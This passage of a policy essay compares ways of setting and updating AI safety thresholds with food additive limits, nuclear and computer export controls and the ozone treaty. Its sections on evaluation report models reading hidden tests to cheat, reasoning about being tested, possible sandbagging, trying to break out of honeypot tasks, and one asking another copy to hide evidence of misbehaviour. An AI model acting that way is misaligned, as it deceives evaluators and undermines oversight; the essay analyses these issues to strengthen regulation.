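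The factor of 100 is partly a convention. Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed it in the 1950s, and JECFA, an international committee on food additives, adopted it in 1957. Lehman and Fitzhugh chose the number arbitrarily, according to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013). It was meant to cover many uncertainties, including differences between animals and people, the greater vulnerability of the sick, and possible interactions between additives. By the early 1980s toxicologists were explaining it as 10 for differences between species multiplied by 10 for differences among people, which no longer accounted for interactions even though the total was still 100.

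In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of 10 into 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a substance and 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react. He picked values whose product was still 10, so that adopting his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" His early analysis of a few medicines and sweeteners had suggested factors from 1.2 to 7,500.

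Renwick's split at least let experts replace part of the convention when they had better evidence. JECFA (2021) reviewed a new study in which rats showed no ill effects from 1,000 mg/kg of benzoic acid a day. The committee also had enough data on how different species process the substance to replace the factor of 4 with 2, which cut the overall factor from 100 to 50. The new acceptable daily intake is $1{,}000/50 = 20$ mg/kg, up from 5. The committee estimated that children who consume a lot of benzoic acid get 7.1 mg/kg a day, which is above the old limit but well below the new one.

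The old limit was low partly because earlier researchers had not tested higher doses in rats. EFSA, the European food safety agency, used a four-generation rat study in which the highest dose was 500 mg/kg, so the study could not have shown that a higher dose was safe. Even the 500 mg/kg figure involved some interpretation, since the Scientific Committee on Food put the top dose in what appears to be the same study at about 750 mg/kg.

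More seriously, the no-effect dose rewards bad experiments. A study with few animals can easily miss a real effect, and the dose that caused the effect then counts as harmless. According to the 2013 review, some no-effect doses conceal effects as large as 25 per cent. Some toxicologists therefore prefer a "benchmark dose". They fit a curve to the results, pick a small response, such as a 5 per cent increase in some injury, and estimate the dose that causes it. They then base the limit on the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. A small, noisy study gives a wide interval and therefore a stricter limit, so a company that wants a looser limit has to pay for a better study.

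The acceptable daily intake does well on outside checking and repeatability, at least once the experts have agreed on a number, but it tracks harm only loosely. Toxicologists generally have in mind an extra risk of about one in 100,000 to one in a million, but nobody can tell whether a given limit achieves that, because animal experiments can't detect risks nearly that small. Food regulators have managed with a fairly rough number because they all calculate it in a similar way and anyone can measure the preservative in a bottle.

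### Equipment at a border

Limits can be defined in words instead of numbers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its members to export certain equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty describes this equipment as "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing nuclear material, but doesn't define that phrase. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, 15 countries that made or might soon make such equipment met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 to agree on a definition, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger.

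The committee produced a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers the inspections. The committee's members represent governments, so it is not strictly an expert body, but its list is a good example of an endpoint that nobody has to estimate. A second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, keeps a similar list. The group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* explains that the list covers nuclear material, reactors, and plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, and their specialised equipment.

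An engineer can compare a crate's contents with the description on the list, and a second engineer will usually agree. The listed equipment is also fairly closely tied to harm, because a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce without it. A determined buyer can still get around the list by mislabelling shipments, buying components separately or building the equipment domestically.

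Dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, are much harder. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a list of them, with about 65 entries according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The group's guidelines describe these as items that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to uninspected nuclear activities. Officials can measure a machine tool's precision or a metal's strength, but they also have to judge what the buyer will do with the item.

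Experts can badly misjudge what equipment is for, even when they have its measurements. In 2001 American officials learned that Iraq was buying thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Analysts at the CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy, who had the same dimensions, thought they were for artillery rockets. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

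General-purpose AI is dual-use almost by definition, and testing how well a model finds software flaws won't show whether attackers or defenders will use it. A model is also a set of files, so it can leave a country without going through customs. The suppliers' lists already include software and technical knowledge, but border inspections do little to control either.

### How long a task can a model complete?

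Most proposed AI limits depend on what a model can do, so they need a measure of ability. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, uses a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

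$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so a model with an 11-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 11 hours. This does not mean the model can run by itself for 11 hours, and it may finish such a task much faster than a person would.

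In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model sometimes found the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

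None of the three treatments is obviously right. If the line is about writing software, a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so recording a failure seems fair. But if the line is about cyberattacks or loss of control, a model that breaks into the marking system has shown some skill at breaking into systems, so recording a failure makes it look less dangerous than it is.

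METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was sensible, but the outside evaluator partly depended on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions and warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

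Estimates of the horizon can be imprecise even when cheating is not a problem. METR earlier estimated the horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a regulator had set a four-hour limit, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

A regulator could borrow the idea behind the benchmark dose and apply the limit to the upper end of the range. Uncertainty would then count against the developer, giving it a reason to pay for longer tasks and for tests that are harder to cheat. This works only if the tests are already reasonably informative. With an upper end of 11,400 hours, the model would fail any limit a regulator might set.

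The time horizon also tracks harm only indirectly. The tasks all involve software, so they are little guide to whether a model could help with biological weapons. A 50 per cent success rate is also not a meaningful threshold if failing has little consequence for an attacker. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten, and who can try 20 times without being caught, has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

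### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. They score better if they use fewer moves. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations so the model could keep working from them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports scores for different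 levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra performed far better, and cost less to run, with the developer's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

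OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. When Astra arrived, many news reports compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake.

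Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the other harness to see what a model can do with the tools built for it. A safety regulator needs both scores, because a common set-up treats companies fairly, but the higher score is a better guide to danger, since attackers will use whatever set-up works best. If the regulator writes one set-up into its rules, as the proposed common threshold for cyberattacks would do, it has to check regularly whether people have found a better one.

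ARC-AGI-3 would be a poor endpoint for a safety limit anyway, because it doesn't test anything dangerous. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and a narrow format, unlike the real world. But a better harness can also turn a model that fails into one that succeeds on tests of hacking or biology.

### When a model recognises a test

For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. These emissions could be measured, but the company still gamed the test. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure emissions while the cars were being driven.

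Something similar can happen with an AI model without anyone programming it to. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, from clues such as an implausible scenario, an oddly tidy set of files or a question that resembles a published benchmark. A model that responds to these clues may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. It may also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because benzoic acid affects a rat the same way inside and outside an experiment.

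METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. This makes a low score harder to interpret. It doesn't prove that the model underperformed, since a model can notice a test and still do its best.

Good results on tests of behaviour are hard to interpret for the same reason. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which a model faced very hard hacking tasks and could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI took this as a sign that Astra was better aligned, meaning more inclined to stay within its instructions. That may well be right, but a model that had become better at spotting honeypots would also score zero. METR had warned in June that it might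 become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Testers have several ways to reduce the problem. They can build tests from real work, compare a model's test results with its behaviour in everyday use, or train a copy of the model to try as hard as possible on the dangerous task. They can also read the model's written reasoning, although this helps only if the developer has not trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training. It also says that outsiders can't confirm most of this with a test just before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

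Regulators can rely on tests much more to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-protected computer has shown that it can, provided that it didn't cheat or remember the answer. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor harness or too little time, or it may have held back.

### Acting before the tests are conclusive

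OpenAI had to deal with this in August 2026, while it was still developing Astra. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" level for cyber abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

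On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had not classified the model as Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, but it immediately tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. By 18 August the company cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical, and on 1 September it declared the model Critical.

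OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company reached its decision. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, where a model has seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

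Human experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It built an attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

These results are impressive, but they don't settle by themselves whether the model crossed the line. OpenAI did not define how many systems count as "many", and the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. It decided from the evidence as a whole that the model had crossed the line. Another group of experts could have looked at the same evidence and asked for tests on more targets.

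Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, since publishing working attacks would help criminals. But OpenAI was reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether the flaws are real. A working attack on software that its makers believed secure is a bit like a centrifuge in a crate, because experts can recognise it without agreeing on how to score a test.

OpenAI's decision is also more believable because it had drawbacks for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. Outsiders should look harder at decisions that a model is below the line, because a company has a much stronger motive to reach them, even though calling a model "too powerful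 to release freely" may be good advertising.

Food regulators have long acted on incomplete evidence. In 1994 the Scientific Committee on Food gave benzoic acid only a temporary acceptable intake because it wanted more evidence about birth defects and genetic damage, and it specified the studies it needed. The industry argued that other research had already answered the questions. The committee compiled its own summary of the genetic studies and agreed in 2002.

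"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for precautions, but it needs to come with something like the committee's list of missing studies. If the tests are weak enough, nobody can rule out anything about a capable model. Companies would then face the strictest safeguards for every release or, more likely, stop taking the phrase seriously. An expert body that used this trigger would need to specify what evidence would clear a model and what evidence would count against it.

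It would also need to measure the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate is not the chance of stopping an attack, because an attacker can try more than once and OpenAI has other layers of protection that may block a request or catch the user. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts with the same odds, there would be a 59 per cent chance of at least one getting past the refusals, though real attempts are not independent.

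### Computing power and safety cases

If abilities are so hard to measure, a regulator might prefer to limit something simpler. The amount of computation used in training is the obvious candidate. For most language models, engineers can estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about

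$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, just under the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. An inspector could compare a company's figure with the number of chips it used and for how long. There is room for argument about what to include, such as the computation spent on generating training data, but the model can't sandbag.

Computation is still a poor proxy for risk, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less of it. A company can also make a model more capable without exceeding the training limit, by training a small model on a large one's answers or by letting a model use more computation when it answers questions. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent depending on the settings, with the same training computation each time.

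A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Used this way, it resembles the nuclear trigger list, but a large training run is a weaker sign of danger than a centrifuge, because enriching uranium still requires specialised equipment, while developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation.

Alternatively, experts can judge the whole body of evidence instead of looking for a single number. Several industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to submit one to the regulator since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer could argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop people from misusing it,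 or that containment would hold if the model tried to escape. The developer would have to support each step of the argument with test results, expert trials or records of the model's behaviour in use.

Having reviewers judge a developer's safety argument fits the evidence about AI better than a pass mark does. A developer can't satisfy the reviewers by training its model for one test, and the reviewers can give less weight to a suspiciously low score. But a judgement is harder to check than a number, two panels may disagree, and the developer writes the argument being judged.

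Safety cases have failed in other fields. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An expert body could guard against this by deciding in advance which tests an AI safety case must include and which results would mean it had failed, and by having its own staff repeat some of the tests.

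## Can a committee revise its lines as fast as AI changes?

Even a good test goes out of date if the technology keeps improving. American officials had this problem in the 1990s when they limited exports of powerful computers, which can forecast the weather or help design nuclear weapons. Companies needed a licence to sell countries such as China and Russia any computer faster than a set limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This is a close precedent for an AI threshold, because computers had both civilian and military uses and were improving every few months.

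### Export limits on computers

The export control limit for high-performance computers rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002, nearly ten doublings in ten years (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). From 1996, the table gives the limits for civilian buyers in countries of concern. Military buyers there faced lower limits until August 2000.

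| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | About 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3 years 6 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years, then a new unit |

The government could change the limit quickly, and did so five times between July 1999 and January 2002. It did this by following the market. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, officials based the August 2000 limit on what manufacturers expected to sell within six months. The industry expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the limit at 28,000.

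The law also required the President to tell Congress about every military use of computers up to the new limit and explain what those uses meant for national security. His report covered 22 of 172 known uses and did not assess the security impact of any.

The industry's forecasts were not always right, either. The government justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that ten named manufacturers would make servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors widely available in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that by May only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them. Some of the others had no plans to, because they saw no software or customers for such a powerful machine.

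Congress had tried to slow the increases. It required exporters to notify the government of sales above a separate limit, which the President could raise only after a six-month wait. In August 2000 he announced that the notification limit would rise to 28,000 MTOPS the following February. By February he had raised the main limit to 85,000 MTOPS.

The unit of measurement changed much more slowly than the limits did. A government-commissioned study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls because it depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory. By 1997 experts were finding that a machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters. GAO found that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS,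 two and a half times the limit at the time. Clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they did not match a single powerful machine. The State Department still thought that clusters had made the controls ineffective.

GAO recommended an expert panel in December 2000. The Commerce Department convened one in 2004, and the government adopted the panel's new formula in February 2006, with a limit of 0.75 "weighted teraflops". Officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over the other values they considered, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006). Before the change, some people defended MTOPS as imperfect but better than no measure, and it did at least give exporters and officials a common standard.

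The Defense Department said the analysis was missing because computers had too many military uses, and changed too fast, for anyone to assess them all. It added that exported computers soon became obsolete. GAO replied that a computer too old for the US government might still be useful to another country's military. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an account that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS computer. New desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. A 958-MTOPS computer was as useful for designing a fighter in 2004 as before, but an export licence could no longer stop anyone from getting one.

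So officials had two reasons to consider raising the limit. The military risk might be smaller than they had thought, or the control might have stopped working. They mostly studied the second. An AI committee would have the same problem if people could freely download a model as capable as the ones it was restricting. When the committee relaxes a limit because it can't enforce it, it should say so openly, so that governments know the danger remains and can prepare for it in other ways.

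### A yearly list that 42 governments agree

Governments also coordinate these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that maintains common lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export its members should control. Government experts review the lists, and all the members make the decisions by consensus at a meeting, usually in December, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains.

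The lists have no legal force until each government adopts them. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the members agreed to stop controlling certain underwater cameras and lights because they no longer saw any military significance in them. The European Commission adopted the change on 14 September 2026, with effect from 20 November, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). An engineer who spotted the problem just after the December 2024 meeting would have waited nearly two years for European law to change.

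The system can loosen or tighten numerical limits. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the same European update loosened limits on industrial lasers and tightened one on machines that make DNA. The DNA limit came from the Australia Group, a similar body for chemical and biological goods. It used to cover machines that could make continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases, the units of genetic code, and now covers those that can make more than 500.

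Adding a new type of item is harder, because any Wassenaar member can block it. Russia has vetoed new entries, and the members have failed to agree on several major proposals since 2022, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. The EU got around this in 2025. Its member states committed to controlling quantum computers and very powerful chips, and the Commission added these to the EU's own list.

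In 2026 the EU extended the chip controls to less powerful data-centre chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. This helps with a modern version of the clustering problem, in which a buyer combines many smaller chips to replace one above the limit.

Acting without the group's agreement is faster, but it makes cooperation harder. When the United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, State Department officials warned that it might be harder to reach consensus on other controls later. The slow discussions were still useful. SIPRI notes that members used Wassenaar meetings to discuss the controls on quantum computers and chips that governments later adopted on their own.

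### How much changes between reviews

A simple formula shows how far behind a committee can fall. If some ability doubles every $D$ months and the committee reviews its limits every $T$ months, then between reviews the ability grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/D}$$

The usual measure for AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing. Estimates of its doubling time vary a lot. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and would slightly lengthen the recent doubling time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly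 four months.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| 3 years | About 5,000 times | 512 times | 48 times |

On the middle estimate, a committee that meets once a year would find models completing tasks eight times as long as at its last meeting. A major regulation could plausibly take three years to write, and the models at the end would have little in common with those at the start. A committee that reviewed its limits quarterly would keep up reasonably well on any of these estimates.

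Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, so the three-year figures are best read as a warning about slow procedures. METR can't say precisely where the trend stands now, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Other measures look less dramatic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test scores into an index. The leading score has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, but nobody knows how much danger a point represents.

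Task length does not measure danger either. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long does not cause eight times as much harm. Models' success rate at the simulated network takeover stayed at zero while time horizons grew, then jumped, and models that scored better on written biology questions did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how soon a committee's tests will be out of date than for predicting how much more dangerous models will become.

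### How quickly tests wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch published in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to tell the best models apart.

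The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Errors in the test may therefore have caused some of the early failures. But if Tier 4 had about the same share of errors as the rest, those errors would account for less than half of the rise.

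Other tests have become less useful for different reasons. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, selected because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, according to Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems. On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games described earlier, the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September.

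None of these tests measures a dangerous ability, but tests that do can also become too easy, as OpenAI's test of known software flaws did when Astra got full marks.

Saturation matters less if a committee has only one limit to apply. If extra safeguards start at a score of 50 per cent, a model that scores 98 per cent clearly needs them. Saturation becomes a problem when the committee wants to separate dangerous models from even more dangerous ones. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks in February 2026, and within seven months it needed harder tests to decide whether Astra was "Critical". A committee that starts designing a replacement only when a test is saturated will probably have no reliable test for a while, so it would do better to start work on the next test when it adopts the current one.

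### Keeping the line and changing the test

Even if tests wear out this fast, a committee may still be able to set lasting limits for AI, because it can state each limit as a harm and treat the tests as replaceable. Suppose the limit is that no company may release a model that enables a novice to make a pandemic virus. As models' time horizons grow, the committee can keep that limit and change only how it finds out whether a model crosses it. Similarly, chemists have improved their methods for detecting arsenic in water, and regulators haven't had to decide again with each new method how much arsenic is acceptable.

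OpenAI kept its definition of "Critical" when it replaced the test that Astra had made obsolete. A committee that works this way has to be careful about who replaces the tests, because a new test can quietly move the limit, as the change in the American rules for rocket launches did. If a company can switch to a harder test after its model exceeds the limit, it can relax the limit without changing its wording. The committee could guard against this by running the old and new tests on the same models for a few months. If a model is over the limit on the old test but under it on the new one, someone should have to explain why.

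Some limits will need revising even if the tests are excellent. A capability threshold depends on a threat model, which can change while society's tolerance for risk stays the same. In the earlier example of a biological attack, an AI model that made planning perfect raised the chance of success by only one in 2,000, because the practical stages succeeded once in 1,000 tries. If laboratory automation raised the odds of the practical stages to one in 100, the same AI model would add one chance in 200. It would add ten times as much risk without being any more capable, so the committee would have to lower the capability threshold to keep the risk the same.

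Stating limits as harms also doesn't help with a harm that nobody has thought of. A committee in 2025 could have written sensible limits for biological weapons and cyberattacks without anticipating that hundreds of agents would secretly coordinate during a test. Adding a limit for a new kind of harm means arguing afresh about whether it matters, and the Wassenaar members' difficulty in adding new items suggests this will be the slow part. Members of the ozone treaty can similarly tighten limits on chemicals already covered more easily than they can add new chemicals.

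### Changing the rules quickly

Legislators have several ways to let rules change faster than an ordinary law can. The European export list uses delegated amendment, in which the legislature lets another body update the details. The Commission writes the update, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have two months to reject it. Either can extend this by another two months. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.4 during the normal wait and doubles during the longer one. That seems a small delay to accept for giving elected politicians a veto and companies some warning. The Commission's changes must also reflect commitments that the member states have already accepted.

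Controls change faster when national law adopts updates to the international list automatically. Israel's export law refers to the Wassenaar lists "as periodically updated", according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, so new items are controlled there immediately. In some other countries, nothing changes until the government amends its own legislation. But automatic updating can give exporters new legal duties without any decision by their own politicians. Israel isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it has no vote on the changes.

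This approach would suit AI tests better than AI limits. A law could specify the harm to be prevented and require companies to use the latest tests published by an expert body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed updating tests quarterly. Companies would be less certain which tests they would face, but the body could reduce this uncertainty by publishing each new test's general subject and difficulty in advance while keeping the questions secret.

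A limit can also update automatically if it is tied to the state of the industry, for example by requiring extra checks on any model within a certain distance of the best one available. That could be a sensible way to choose which models to inspect, but it would be a bad safety limit because it would loosen every time companies made more capable models. This is roughly what happened with the computer limits.

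An expiry date is supposed to make legislators reconsider a rule by ending it unless they renew it. This went wrong with American export controls. The law behind them expired in August 2001, and Congress did not agree on a replacement until 2018. In the meantime, exporters could rely on the controls staying in force only because presidents used emergency powers in place of legislation, declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

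For AI, it would be safer to put the expiry date on a company's test results. A company might have to test its model again after six months, or after a major improvement to the tools people use with it. If the committee was late with a new test, the old test would still apply and the limit would stay in place.

Emergency powers are the fastest option and the easiest to abuse. Since 2011, British ministers have been able to ban a new drug for up to 12 months while the expert Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs conducts a full review. They must first consult the council or receive its recommendation, and the ban lapses early if Parliament doesn't approve it within 40 sitting days. Ministers first used the power in 2012, on the ketamine substitute methoxetamine, and made the ban permanent the next year after the council finished its review.

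An AI committee could use a similar power when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a limit. It might require extra safeguards for 90 days and say at the start which test results would end the requirement. Developers would find it harder to plan releases, and some would lose money because of safeguards on models that turned out to be safe. To keep orders temporary, the law could let the committee renew them only with new evidence, or only with the legislature's approval.

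## Does it help that few firms are regulated and that they hold the expertise?

A committee can issue an emergency order quickly only if it knows which companies should receive it. This is easier when there are few companies, because the committee can learn how each one works, inspect them all and negotiate with them in one room, much as 15 countries agreed on a list of nuclear equipment in Vienna.

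When few companies make a product, a safety limit is easier to enforce, but those companies often employ most of the people who understand the product. The committee then needs those people for evidence, and perhaps as members, which makes it harder to set a limit independently. Lists of favourable conditions tend to treat the small number of companies and their concentration of expertise as a single condition.

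The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, helps separate them. Its members used the same kind of technical committee for several chemicals, and the committees worked much better for some than for others.

### Engineers on the ozone panels

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. A few large chemical companies made most CFCs. DuPont, the biggest, had about a quarter of the market in the late 1970s, according to Dialogue Earth.

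These companies also knew the most about whether anything could replace CFCs. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two American studies from 1979 that drew on industry surveys and interviews. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 per cent. People who wanted deeper cuts couldn't rebut these figures because they lacked the engineering knowledge. The industry was also slow to supply it. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, reports that DuPont and its British rival ICI stopped their research on alternatives in 1981.

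Both studies proved far too pessimistic. Within 15 years of the treaty, its members had cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent.

The original treaty required governments to cut CFCs by only 50 per cent, in stages, and to review the limits at least every four years with advice from expert panels. The organisers of the technology panel decided in 1988 that private companies had most of the knowledge they needed, so they built the panel around company engineers. They set up a separate working group for each type of use, such as refrigeration, solvents and foams. Most members came from companies that used CFCs, and others from industry associations, governments, universities and campaign groups.

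Accounts differ on how far the organisers kept out the companies that made CFCs. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the organisers excluded producers' experts from the first assessment because negotiators remembered the producers' long history of obstruction, then admitted them in 1990. Gareau says producers could not join the main panel but could sit on the technical committees beneath it. On either account, the producers did not control the panel's first conclusions.

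The working groups asked narrow questions about particular uses, and some of the answers were simple. The IPCC's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* describes how manufacturers discovered that they could make printed circuit boards without using a CFC solvent to clean off solder residue. Large electronics companies formed a cooperative to share such methods. The panel repeatedly told governments that they could make deeper and faster cuts than people had believed, and it was usually right or a little too cautious.

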